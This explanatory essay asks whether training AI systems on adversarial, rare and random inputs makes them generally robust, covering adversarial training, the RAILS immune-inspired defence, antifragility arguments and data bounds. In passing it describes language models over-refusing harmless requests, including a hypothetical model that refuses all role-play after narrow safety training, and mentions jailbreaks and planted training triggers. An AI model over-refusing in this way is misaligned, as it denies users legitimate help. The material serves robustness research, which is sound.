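# Does exposure to adversarial and unusual inputs make AI systems more robust?

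## What exposure, robustness and overfitting mean

Most current artificial intelligence systems learn from examples and tend to fail on inputs that differ from them. Developers therefore deliberately train systems on attacks, rare situations and random disturbances. Exposure here means such training. Running a system on these inputs only to see how it performs is testing, which does not change the system. The dispute is over whether exposure makes a system robust in general, meaning that it keeps working on troublesome inputs that were not in its training, or fixes little beyond the cases it was trained on.

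Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, were illegally passing stopped school buses in autumn 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes how cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. In early December the school district in Austin, Texas, lent the company seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two cars. The district's transport director says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that two or three more violations followed.

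A year later the regulator opened a query into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had counted came after the update, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That question is still open. The count is not a rate per mile, and Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) relays Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. It is also uncertain whether exposure played much of a role. According to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, Waymo told a newspaper that it had collected data with the district on various light patterns and was reviewing them, but it is unclear whether it trained on them. The recall report also mentions design features that keep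 the cars from holding up priority vehicles, so the cause may lie partly in a design decision. Still, the regulator's query is an example of the general question of whether a fix for the cases engineers know about, here certain school buses, also works on new ones.

### Worst-case, rare and random inputs

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes the parameters in many small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the correct answer. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into "cat" and "dog". A language model produces text. An agent acts over a series of steps, and training gives it a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

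Worst-case exposure uses adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person or program has deliberately made or altered so that a model gets them wrong. The alteration can be tiny. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed the answer of a strong image classifier of the time by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store. For a language model, the adversarial example is usually a prompt worded to draw out an answer that the developers trained the model to refuse to give. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the current version of the model and adds them to the training data with the correct answers.

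An edge case is a rare input or situation, such as a school bus with an unusual arrangement of lights, whether or not anyone designed it to cause failure. Developers collect edge cases from real-world use and sometimes stage them. In a honeypot scenario, for example, developers give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave, observe what it does, and may then train on the result.

Random exposure includes noise added to images or sounds, and simulated worlds whose layout or physics changes from one run to the next. Unlike adversarial inputs, random inputs are chosen without regard to the model. An attacker searches for the input that causes the most errors in a particular model, and random sampling is extremely unlikely to find that input when there are many possible inputs.

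### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

A model's robustness to an attack can be judged only if the attack has limits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture uniformly grey, leaving nothing for a classifier to recognise. The threat model is the stated set of changes or actions the attacker is allowed. For images, it is often a cap, written ε, on how much any single pixel may change.

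Given a threat model, Mądry and colleagues treat adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum. For a training set of n examples it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in S}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

where θ stands for the model's parameters, xᵢ for the i-th input, yᵢ for its correct answer, δᵢ for a change to that input, S for the threat model and L for the loss. The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For each input, find the allowed change that makes the loss largest. Average those worst losses over the data. Then choose the parameters that make the average as small as possible. Ordinary training is the same formula with every δᵢ fixed at zero.

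One training step goes roughly like this:

1. The training program draws a batch of inputs with their correct answers.
2. For each input it computes how the loss would respond to a small change in every pixel, and moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats the move several times. For small colour photographs Mądry and colleagues used seven moves of 2 brightness levels each, capped at 8 levels in total on a scale that runs to 255.
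4. It feeds the altered inputs to the model and adjusts the parameters so that the loss on them, measured against the original correct answers, goes down.

By the next batch the model has changed a little, so the program has to compute its attacks afresh.

If the worst-case loss were close to zero on every input, no allowed attack would succeed, whatever method the attacker used. But computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a large neural network, and the repeated moves in steps 2 and 3 only approximate it. Mądry and colleagues restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that it kept ending at very similar losses. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the search comes close to the worst case, and they grant that isolated points with much higher loss may exist.

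Robust error is the share of test inputs on which an allowed attack makes the model fail, but researchers can only count the failures that their own attacks find. They therefore put weight on adaptive attacks, which are developed against a system after its defence is in place. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) list several older defences that looked good until adaptive attacks broke them, and count adversarial training among the most effective methods that remain. However, adversarially trained classifiers often make more mistakes on unaltered inputs. Language models can have a similar problem called over-refusal, in which they turn down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

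### A worked example with 1,000 inputs

Goodfellow and colleagues used a very simple model, the linear classifier, to explain why a chosen change to an input does so much more damage than a random change of the same size. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the products and picks a class according to whether the total is above or below zero.

Suppose that it has 1,000 inputs, that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the threat model lets each input change by at most 0.02. The attacker raises or lowers each input according to the sign of its weight, so that all 1,000 changes push the score the same way. The total push is

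$$1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.2$$

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down by 0.02. Each change moves the score by 0.0002 in one direction or the other, and most of these movements cancel. The typical size of what is left over is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.02 \approx 0.006$$

If the classifier gets an input right with a margin of 0.15, its score is 0.15 on the correct side of zero. Noise would have to be more than twenty times its typical size to change the answer, which does not happen in practice. The attack moves the score to 0.05 on the wrong side.

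The gap widens as inputs are added, because the attacker's push grows in proportion to their number and the random push only with its square root. With 100 inputs, the attacker's push is 0.02 and the random one is 0.002; with 10,000, they are 2 and 0.02. Images have a great many inputs, so the gap for them is large. A changed input counts as an adversarial example only if the correct answer stays the same. For linear classifiers, *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, states that an attack is possible when an input lies further from the true dividing line than from the classifier's own.

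In this example, an attack lowers the classifier's margin on every input by ε times the total size of its weights, which is 0.2. Adversarial training therefore favours weights with a small total size relative to the margins they produce. If 200 of the 1,000 input values carried nearly all the information, a classifier that used only those, with the same weights, would have its margin lowered by only 0.04, and most of the margin might remain. Training on noise has almost no such effect, because noise barely changes the score.

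Goodfellow and colleagues found the same contrast in a neural network that read handwritten digits. Adversarial training cut the share of attacked images it misclassified from 89.4% to 17.9%. Two comparison networks trained on random noise within the same cap still failed on 86.2% and 90.4%. So in this 2014 experiment, random exposure was close to useless against the attack. The linear explanation applies less well to deep networks than Goodfellow and colleagues hoped. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly on the way to an adversarial example than in a random direction, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. The arithmetic shows how small changes can add up, but it does not fully explain why large networks fail.

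### Three meanings of "more robust"

The fall from 89.4% to 17.9% is robustness in a narrow sense, because the test digits were new but the attack was the one used in training. Whether a gain like this holds up depends on overfitting, which means improving on the training cases while staying the same or getting worse on new ones. When the attack is fixed, this takes the form of robust overfitting, in which robust error falls on the training data but rises on new data from the same source. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) documented this on several image datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*.

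"More robust" can also mean that a system withstands attacks other than those in its training. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, notes that adding adversarial examples to the training data does not guarantee robustness to new kinds of attack. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, mentions several kinds, such as rotating an image, sticking a patch on it, altering a single pixel, or searching real photographs for one that the model gets wrong. It also cites work in which making a model more resistant to one type of change made it less resistant to another.

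Overfitting here means that a model has adapted to the patterns of one attack. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained networks against a low-compute attack that changes the image in one large step. When the cap on the change is large, this attack produces only a narrow range of altered images. The networks learned to handle those images but had no resistance to the attack that takes many small steps. Robustness can carry over to a different kind of cap, though. The same team trained a digit classifier with a cap on the change to each pixel, and it also held up well when they capped the overall size of the change instead.

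The third meaning concerns distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets later, with no attacker involved. For example, a classifier trained on sunny-day pictures may struggle in rain (*An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, 2025). Inputs of a kind absent from the training data are called out-of-distribution. This is a matter of degree, since a blizzard differs more from a sunny day than drizzle does. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness under the European Union's AI Act, calls resistance to such changes natural robustness and distinguishes it from adversarial robustness. The distinction matters because changes caused by lighting, weather or camera defects can be large, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that training against small worst-case changes does not capture them.

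Under distribution shift, overfitting usually means that a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. The standard example is a set of bird photographs in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A model can score well on these photographs by using the background, but it then misclassifies a duck in a field.

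A system can become more robust in one of these senses and less robust in another. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, study this with artificial data that contain one genuine cue and one shortcut, and test on data in which the shortcut is useless. They train one classifier, attack the training data with it, and train a second classifier on the result. When the shortcut separates the classes more cleanly than the genuine cue, strong attacks can make the second classifier rely more on the shortcut, plausibly because perturbing both cues equally obscures the weaker one first. When the genuine cue separates the classes more cleanly, the attacks reduce that reliance, and they often help when the shortcut is moderately reliable too. These are simple classifiers on synthetic data, so the result is weak evidence of how often either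 case arises in practice. But it shows that better resistance to attack is not, by itself, evidence of better performance under natural change.

### The views in dispute

One view is that exposure builds general resistance, as infection does in an immune system. The strongest version of this view is that exposure makes a system antifragile, the writer Nassim Taleb's word for things that improve under shocks rather than just withstanding them. A second view is that exposure teaches a system to handle only the cases in its training and leaves it brittle elsewhere. A third is that the result depends on how varied the exposure is and what developers teach along with it.

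## The view that exposure strengthens AI systems as infection strengthens immunity

### Antifragility

In *Antifragile* (2012), Taleb sorts things by what shocks do to them. A wine glass breaks and a steel block stays the same, but a muscle that lifts weights grows, so only the muscle is antifragile.

If upward and downward shocks are equally likely, a system benefits from them on average when it gains more from the upward ones than it loses from the downward ones. A system that gains 3 from an upward shock and loses 1 from a downward one gains 1 per shock on average. If the figures are reversed, it loses 1 per shock. *Preparing for Black Swans* (Jin, 2024) reports that the formal definition Taleb later wrote with Raphael Douady measures how extreme gains and losses respond to rising volatility. It adds that the definition limits the claim that shocks are beneficial, because too much volatility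 causes irreversible damage.

Jin adapts the idea to agents that make a series of decisions in a changing environment. His measure is regret, the total loss from the agent's choices minus the total loss from the best choice at each moment. He calls a system antifragile if its regret grows less than in proportion to how much the environment changes. If regret grew with the square root of that change, for example, four times as much change would only double the regret. This definition is weaker than Taleb's concept, since regret still rises as the environment changes more.

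Even the weaker property is unattainable in some environments. Suppose that a new toss of a fair coin determines which of two actions is right at each step. An agent will be wrong half the time no matter how many tosses it has seen, because past tosses contain no information about the next one. Jin discusses proofs of this kind and replies that real environments usually have regularities an agent can learn. He adds that designers who assume too much regularity may rule out the surprises they want to prepare for.

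### The case for exposure after deployment

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, base a programme for AI safety on antifragility. Developers usually check robustness before release, against a fixed set of tests or a fixed threat model. Jin and Lee think this gives false confidence. Conditions change after the test, and they note that new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a language model's safeguards) often appear within days of an update. Even if conditions stayed the same, developers' knowledge of them would be incomplete, and a certificate of robustness may discourage them from looking for the gaps. They also argue that systems which meet no new challenges decay, as their abilities narrow to the tasks they are optimised for.

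They propose continuing to expose systems to rare events and new attacks after deployment, in a controlled way. Most of this exposure would take place in simulations or isolated test networks. When a test requires real-world conditions, developers would release an update to a few users first and watch for near misses. Companies would report vulnerabilities to a shared register, like the one for ordinary software. Each failure should prepare the system for related failures as well as for the same failure happening again. Jin and Lee compare such disruptions to vaccinations, and their other examples include exercise, controlled burning in forests, and bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics.

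These examples involve different mechanisms. A muscle grows in response to the stress it undergoes. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to reproduce, so the population becomes more resistant without any individual bacterium getting stronger. Jin and Lee's "system" is often closer to the bacterial population, because much of their argument concerns a community of developers that updates its understanding of the threats. Such a community can learn a great deal from each failure even if every model it releases has only narrow fixes. Evidence that AI safety engineering improves with experience therefore does not by itself show that exposure makes a trained model generally robust.

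A deployed model whose parameters stay fixed does not weaken from disuse, but it can become less suited to its task as the world changes. Further training on a narrow task can also damage its other abilities. Both are good reasons to keep testing and to train on fresh data, which need not be adversarial.

### A real and a perceived decision process

Jin and Lee support their position with a formal argument about Markov decision processes. These describe a task by its states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the rewards. The value of a policy is the total reward an agent can expect from following it, often with later rewards given less weight.

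The argument involves two such processes. The real one, M, has the true probabilities and rewards. The perceived one, M†, has the probabilities and rewards that the agent or its developers believe in, and these may be off because people tend to underrate rare events or misjudge losses. The agent chooses the policy π† that is best in the perceived process, but it has to act in the real one. Its shortfall at time t is

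$$\Delta(t) = V_{M}(\pi^{*}) - V_{M}(\pi^{\dagger}_{t})$$

where π* is the policy that is best in the real process and V with the subscript M is a policy's real value. Jin and Lee call this the robustness gap. When it is large they speak of a black swan event, borrowing Taleb's term for a rare and severe surprise.

Take a delivery robot that can use a long road, worth 8 points, or a bridge, worth 10. On one crossing in a hundred the bridge collapses, which costs 1,000 points. The bridge's real value is then

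$$0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 1{,}000 = -0.1$$

If the developers treat a collapse as impossible, the robot values the bridge at 10 and takes it. The gap is 8 − (−0.1) = 8.1 points.

Jin and Lee adapt their theorems from earlier work with two colleagues. The first theorem says that there is no gap if the process has only two states or lasts a single step. With a single step, no chance event comes between the action and its reward, and a distortion that keeps the rewards in order leaves the best action on top. The second says that with at least three states and two steps, one can construct mistaken beliefs under which the agent's preferred policy is disastrous. A corollary then puts a floor under the gap:

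$$\Delta(t) \ge c^{\dagger} - (\delta^{\dagger} + \varepsilon^{*})$$

Here c† is at most the error in the perceived value of the chosen policy, δ† is at least the margin by which that policy looks better than the truly best policy, and ε* is at least the error in the perceived value of the best policy. For the robot, we can set these to 10.1, 2 and 0, so the floor is 8.1, which equals the gap.

Jin and Lee's theorems do not establish their conclusion that black swan events are inevitable in any sufficiently rich environment. The second theorem shows that damaging misperceptions can exist, but an agent with accurate beliefs has none, however many states there are. The corollary assumes a large misjudgement, so it does not show that one is inevitable. Their historical evidence supports the conclusion better. Researchers thought several kinds of attack were unlikely or impractical until someone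 demonstrated them, including attacks through physical objects and hidden triggers planted during training. This is a good reason to expect that developers are wrong about something now.

Exposure will not necessarily correct them. Jin and Lee correctly observe that the gap shrinks as the perceived process approaches the real one, and they propose exposure as a way to bring the two closer. But the robot can learn about collapsing bridges only if a bridge collapses in its training, and developers who think this is impossible will not put it in their simulator. If the robot learns on the real bridge instead, it has a 37% chance of crossing a hundred times without a collapse, and it loses 1,000 points when the bridge does collapse.

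Exposing a system to a danger too often in training can also make it overly cautious. Suppose real bridges collapse once in 100,000 crossings but simulated ones once in 100. A robot trained in the simulator will always take the long road, unnecessarily losing about 2 points per trip. That loss also counts towards the robustness gap.

Jin and Lee define a system as antifragile if its average gap falls over time, and as fragile if the gap grows. This definition does not include shocks, so a robot that improved by studying maintenance records would qualify. Showing that exposure caused the improvement would require comparing an exposed system with an otherwise identical one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. Their paper is a position paper and contains no such experiment.

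They acknowledge that machine learning has achieved little antifragility so far. They list models that adapt quickly to new tasks after varied training, rounds of adversarial data collection, and red-teaming, in which people attack a model so that its developers can fix it. They say these examples often show only parts of antifragility, such as quick adaptation or repeated patching. Adversarial training done in separate cycles between model versions can, they say, turn into a game of whack-a-mole. They call shrinking the gap systematically an "open problem".

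### How acquired immunity works

With so little direct evidence, the view owes much of its appeal to biology. The part of the immune system that learns from infection is acquired, or adaptive, immunity. Its main actors are B cells, which produce antibodies, and T cells, which kill infected cells and help direct the response. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RAILS*, treat the response of B cells as a search that starts with diversity and ends with a close match. In outline, it goes like this:

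1. Before any infection, each B cell assembles the gene for its receptor from randomly chosen segments. The body ends up with an enormous range of receptors, most of which fit nothing it has ever met. It removes or silences many of the cells that bind strongly to its own tissue.
2. When a foreign molecule, called an antigen, arrives, the few cells whose receptors happen to bind it start to multiply.
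3. Their descendants gather in temporary structures, where the receptor genes mutate rapidly. The cells that bind the antigen more strongly multiply again, and the cycle repeats.
4. Some of the resulting cells become plasma cells, which release antibodies against the current infection. Others become memory cells, which can persist for years and respond faster next time.

Memory cells also give partial protection against related strains, to the extent that these share the parts the cells' receptors bind to. How much this helps depends on the germ. Measles vaccination usually protects for decades because those parts of the virus hardly change, but manufacturers have to update influenza vaccines regularly because the influenza virus keeps changing.

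Each step has a rough counterpart in machine learning, but the match is never complete.

| In the immune system | Nearest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Random receptors exist before any infection | Several models with different random starting parameters | Adversarial training usually has one model and no stock of defences against unknown attacks |
| Cells that bind the antigen multiply | Training changes the parameters to lower the loss | Selection leaves most other cells alone, while training changes parameters that many inputs share |
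| Receptors mutate and compete again | Repeated training steps, or an evolutionary search | Training steps follow the slope of the loss instead of trying random changes |
| Memory cells persist | Trained parameters, or stored examples | Later training can overwrite the parameters |
| Related strains meet partial protection | Correct answers on inputs close to the training cases | Two attacks that look alike to a person may be very different to the model |

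The most serious mismatch is probably over shared parameters. The B cells that respond to influenza are mostly different from those that remember tetanus, so a person can add one immunity to another with little interference. A neural network uses largely the same parameters for all its inputs. This helps explain how training against one type of change can weaken a model against another, as some experiments in FAR.AI's survey found. The immune system also begins with a huge stock of receptors that don't depend on past infections, so part of its ability to deal with new germs comes from this stock rather than from exposure.

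### RAILS, a defence modelled on B cells

RAILS is the most literal attempt to carry the mechanism over. The name stands for Robust Adversarial Immune-inspired Learning System, and engineers and biologists at the University of Michigan built it around an ordinary image classifier. "The immune system is built for surprises", one of the project's leaders, Indika Rajapakse, says in Michigan Engineering's *Immune to hacks*. When a new image comes in, RAILS runs a small evolution of its own:

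1. From each class in the training data, it picks the images most similar to the new one, judging by distance in the classifier's internal layers. Every class gets the same number of candidates, so that an attack cannot shut out the right class at the start.
2. It combines the pixels of two candidates from the same class and adds random noise to some of the offspring, which keep their parents' label.
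3. It gives the candidates closest to the new image the best chance of further offspring, and repeats this for up to ten generations on small colour photographs.
4. The closest 5% of the final population vote on the answer. RAILS can store the closest 25% as memory.

The underlying assumption is that an attack moves an image only slightly, so descendants of the true class can still get closest to it.

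Wang and colleagues compared RAILS with two other defences on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. One was an adversarially trained network. The other was deep k-nearest neighbours, which looks for similar training images in the network's layers but, unlike RAILS, does not evolve them. RAILS did best under all eight types of attack they tried. The table shows the share of images each defence classified correctly under four of these attacks and with no attack.

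| Condition | RAILS | Nearest neighbours | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.0% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| Many small steps, cap of 8 levels | 52.0% | 41.7% | 32.6% |
| Adversarial patch | 53.5% | 42.7% | 31.1% |
| Boundary attack, which uses only the model's answers | 70.6% | 64.2% | 37.8% |
| Attack on the search for similar images | 45.5% | 37.8% | 34.2% |

The comparison somewhat overstates RAILS's advantage. The adversarially trained network was trained on changes of up to 4 brightness levels but tested on changes of up to 8. RAILS was also built on such a network, so its lead is the gain from adding the search to adversarial training. On unaltered images, RAILS was about 5 points less accurate. Only the last attack in the table was designed to counter the search, and it targets the choice of candidates, not the evolution that follows. An attack designed to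 counter both steps might do more damage.

A bigger problem for the immune analogy is that these results hardly concern exposure. The search starts over for each image and doesn't change the classifier, so it resembles fighting off a current infection rather than being stronger after an earlier one. Even the evolution provides only part of the benefit. When Wang and colleagues switched it off in a test with 2,000 images, accuracy under attack fell from 59.2% to 55.7%.

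The researchers ran one test of memory, on handwritten digits. RAILS processed some test images and stored 3,000 evolved examples, which the researchers added to the training data, increasing it by 5%. They then attacked 1,000 other digits. The nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy rose from 68.3% to 70.6%, with no loss on unaltered digits. That is about 23 more correct digits, reported without error bars, so chance may account for a good part of the gain. Because the test used new digits but no new kind of attack, it shows at best a small gain in robustness in the narrow sense.

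Another experiment compared how the search progressed with how real B cells did. The biologists immunised mice with one egg-white protein, took cells from the spleen, and exposed them to either the same protein or a different one. The computer version started with candidates chosen for a picture of a cat and presented them with either the cat or a deer. Michigan Engineering reported that Alfred Hero, the engineer who co-led the work, found the two sets of learning curves "exactly the same". The paper says only that they are similar, and each biological curve is a smooth line through five measurements.

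Even if the curves were similar, they would tend to count against the claim of general resistance. Candidates suited to the cat never reached a solution for the deer. The paper reports that the mouse cells grew most when exposed to the same protein again and responded more weakly to the other. How far this shows cross-protection is unclear, because the paper calls the second protein "very different" in one place and "similar but non-identical" in another.

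### Immune cells can be fooled in the same way

*Attack and defence in cellular decision-making* (Rademaker, Bengio and François, 2018) shows that standard models of immune recognition have adversarial examples, and that these are mathematically close to those that fool image classifiers. One would not expect the immune system to have such examples if exposure made it generally robust.

A T cell has to detect a few foreign molecules among a great many harmless ones from the body itself. To a first approximation it goes by how long a molecule stays bound to its receptors. In the simplest model that Rademaker and colleagues consider, the cell responds if the average binding time is above a threshold. With equal binding rates, the average is

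$$T = \frac{\sum_i L_i\, \tau_i}{\sum_i L_i}$$

where Lᵢ is the number of molecules of type i and τᵢ is their binding time. One of their simulations has 100 foreign molecules with a binding time of 6, so that T is 6. Adding 1,000 of the body's own molecules with a binding time of only 0.1 brings T down to (600 + 100) / 1,100, or about 0.64. If the threshold is 3, the cell no longer responds, although all the foreign molecules are still there.

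Biologists call this antagonism, and they have observed it in real T cells. It works like the attack on the classifier with 1,000 inputs, where many tiny changes added up to a large one. Rademaker and colleagues derived it by attacking the cell model with the method that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images. They also cite work suggesting that HIV escapes T cells partly by producing variants that act as antagonists.

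T cells have a defence. A bound molecule has to hold on through a chain of chemical steps before it counts, so brief contacts count for very little. A model with one more such step in both parts of the formula replaces the average with

$$T = \frac{\sum_i L_i\, \tau_i^{2}}{\sum_i L_i\, \tau_i}$$

This is again 6 with the 100 foreign molecules alone, but adding the 1,000 weak ones now lowers it only to 3,610 / 700, or about 5.2, so the cell still responds.

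Rademaker and colleagues built the same idea into a network that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. A filter pushes faint pixels towards black before the image reaches the network. At the settings they used, a pixel at 20% of full brightness drops to about 1%, and one at 90% rises to about 95%. This removed the faint background pattern that the attack relied on. They also tested attacks that change a few pixels strongly, using various pairs of digits and with a second filter that averages neighbouring pixels. These attacks could still change the network's answers, but many of the altered digits had become ambiguous to people as well, so these are not clear adversarial examples.

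The defence is a fixed formula that people chose, not something the network learned by being attacked. In T cells, too, the chain of chemical steps is inherited rather than acquired through infections. Exposure may have had a role over evolutionary time. Rademaker and colleagues mention that when researchers evolved such recognition circuits on a computer, the simplest ones were highly prone to antagonism, and removing it required changing the goal in a way much like adversarial training. This gives some support to the idea that selection under attack can produce a general defence, but it required redesigning the circuit, not just adjusting a finished one.

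### When immune memory does harm

Immune memory can make it harder for the immune system to adapt to a new strain. After a first influenza infection, a later strain often reactivates memory cells that the first one produced. These cells respond quickly to the features the two strains share, which can limit the response of new cells that would fit the later strain better. Immunologists call this imprinting, or original antigenic sin. Early exposure protects if the shared features are the ones that matter for stopping the virus. Otherwise, the person may respond less well to the new strain than someone without the earlier memory.

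A body therefore has to balance specific memory against broad memory. Suppose it can maintain 100 memory cells and needs 20 matching ones to stop an infection early. If all 100 match one strain, the body is very well protected against that strain but vulnerable to the rest. If it divides the cells evenly among five strains, it has just enough for each, but with ten strains it has only 10 cells for each, too few to stop any of them early. The best balance depends on how much the next strain is likely to differ from the last, which the body cannot determine in advance.

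RAILS involves a version of this choice. It uses the closest 5% of its candidates to answer but stores the closest 25%, because Wang and colleagues expect less exact matches to cover more future attacks. They do not report how protection changes with a narrower or wider selection.

Autoimmunity is the opposite failure, in which the defence attacks what it should leave alone. In rheumatic fever, for example, antibodies against streptococcal bacteria from a throat infection can also bind to heart tissue, because some molecules in the two are similar. The robot that avoids safe bridges and a language model whose safety training makes it refuse harmless requests make a comparable mistake.

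Rademaker and colleagues suggest that making T cells more resistant to antagonists may involve a trade-off, because the chemical steps that protect the cells also make them less sensitive to weak signals. T cells are selected using those signals as they mature in the thymus, an organ in the chest, where they must show some response to the body's own molecules but not too much.

RAILS has an optional first stage that plays a similar role, picking out suspicious images so that only those go through the slow search. When set to catch 95% of successful attacks, it also flags 56% of harmless images. For RAILS this mostly means extra computation, but a system that rejected every flagged image would reject more than half of its legitimate inputs.

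## The view that exposure teaches narrow fixes

Unlike the immune system, a neural network has no ready stock of defences, so any resistance it gains from exposure has to come from the training examples. Sceptics think that this usually produces a narrow fix, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training contains a finite number of failures.
2. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters, makes the cheapest change that removes those failures.
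3. The cheapest change is often a shortcut tied to how those failures look.
4. Failures that look different therefore remain.
5. The developers' existing tests no longer reveal them, because the model now passes those tests.

### A shortcut in a language model

Suppose a language model has given harmful answers to 500 prompts, 480 of which ask it to play a character in a story, and its developers train it to refuse all 500. The model can get 96% of these cases right by refusing every request for role-play. Only the other 20 prompts then add much to the loss, so further training puts little pressure on the model to learn the harder distinction between harmful and harmless requests, and it may memorise the 20 instead.

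A model that has learned to refuse all role-play requests will turn away a novelist who wants help with a villain's dialogue. It may still answer a harmful request that someone presents as a translation exercise. But if the developers test it on 100 new role-play attacks, it will refuse them all, so the test won't reveal either problem.

The example is invented, but image classifiers do learn this way. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites work in which networks gave the same object different labels in different surroundings, and suggests that they may rely on background or texture. It also describes "unlearnable examples", training images to which researchers have added noise that makes the training error easy to reduce. Networks trained on these images do terribly on ordinary test images, apparently because they learn the added noise instead of the objects. Agents can take shortcuts too, for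 instance by following the opponent's paddle instead of the ball in the video game Pong.

### Objections to the argument

Training contains finitely many failures, but adversarial training looks for the worst of all the allowed changes to each training image, so it covers, at least approximately, infinitely many altered images. Only the number of original images and the range of attacks are limited.

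The claim about the easiest change is empirical only if one can measure how easy a change is to learn independently of the result. Otherwise one could call any solution the easiest after the fact. The unlearnable examples pass this test, since the researchers chose the easy pattern in advance. But the easiest solution can also be a broad one. If the 500 harmful prompts had used 500 different disguises, a single rule about harmful requests might have been easier to learn than 500 separate fixes. The developers could also have blocked the shortcut by adding harmless role-play with helpful answers, but not by adding more data of the same kind. *One-Pixel Shortcut* points out that shortcuts persist when the collected data share a bias such as similar backgrounds.

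Larger models may also make general solutions easier to learn. The best theoretical support comes from *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026). It measures a classifier's stability by the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. Under certain assumptions about the data, including some unavoidable error, it proves that a classifier that fits n training examples with only about n parameters is very likely to be unstable. High stability takes about n × d parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values each, that is about 154 million parameters. The requirement may be much lower if the images vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways.

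Stability increased with network size when von Berg and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. However, their theorem implies only that small models cannot both fit the data closely and be highly stable. It does not imply that training will lead a large model to a general solution. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects such limits to robust error on new data, but it also proves only what a close fit rules out, without showing which solution training will find.

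The evidence is mixed on whether other failures remain. Mądry and colleagues, for example, trained a digit classifier on attacks with a cap on how much each pixel could change, and it also resisted attacks with a different kind of cap.

Whether developers find the remaining failures depends on how they check for them. One method is a certificate, which proves that no allowed change to the input alters the answer, including changes nobody has tried. But certificates are often conservative, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, so a classifier may be more robust than anyone can prove. Another method is to keep one family of attacks out of training and use it only for testing. If developers use neither method, a narrow fix may remove the only visible failure that could have led them to a wider fault.

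### Why robustness can take more data

Sceptics can also point to theoretical reasons why robustness requires a lot of data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) consider inputs of d numbers, each input belonging to one of two classes. Each class has a centre, and the two centres are mirror images. Each input is its class's centre plus independent, bell-shaped noise of typical size σ on every number. The centre's numbers are typically around 1 in size, while σ can be as large as a constant times the fourth root of d, so the noise on any single number can be much larger than the signal. An attacker may change each number by up to ε.

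One labelled example is enough for an accurate linear classifier, because the example can itself serve as the weights. If each input has d = 3,072 numbers, the class centres consist only of +1s and −1s, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 4.8, this classifier gets only about 1% of new inputs wrong. The signal accumulates over the 3,072 numbers, while most of the noise cancels.

However, the weights also contain the noise from that one example, which makes them large and gives an attacker more to exploit. With ε = 0.25, the robust error is close to 50%. Averaging five labelled examples removes much of this noise and brings the robust error below 1%.

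Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples n needed for low robust error satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c and c′ are constants that do not depend on d. The lower limit applies to every learning method, when the centre is drawn at random and σ is of the order of the fourth root of d. The upper limit requires that ε be neither very small nor above a quarter. Since one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, robustness needs more data by a factor of at least order √d / log d when ε is fixed. For d = 3,072 this is

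$$\frac{\sqrt{3{,}072}}{\log 3{,}072}\approx\frac{55.4}{8.0}\approx 7$$

and for colour photographs of 256 by 256 pixels it is about 36. Because of the constants and ε², these figures are not estimates of how many more photographs a developer would need. They only indicate how the requirement grows with the size of the input.

In the proof, the attacker estimates the centre from the same examples as the learner, and shifts each new input towards the other class by that estimate. With few examples, every number in the best estimate is close to zero, so the shift stays within the cap. The two classes then look alike to any learner that has seen only those examples.

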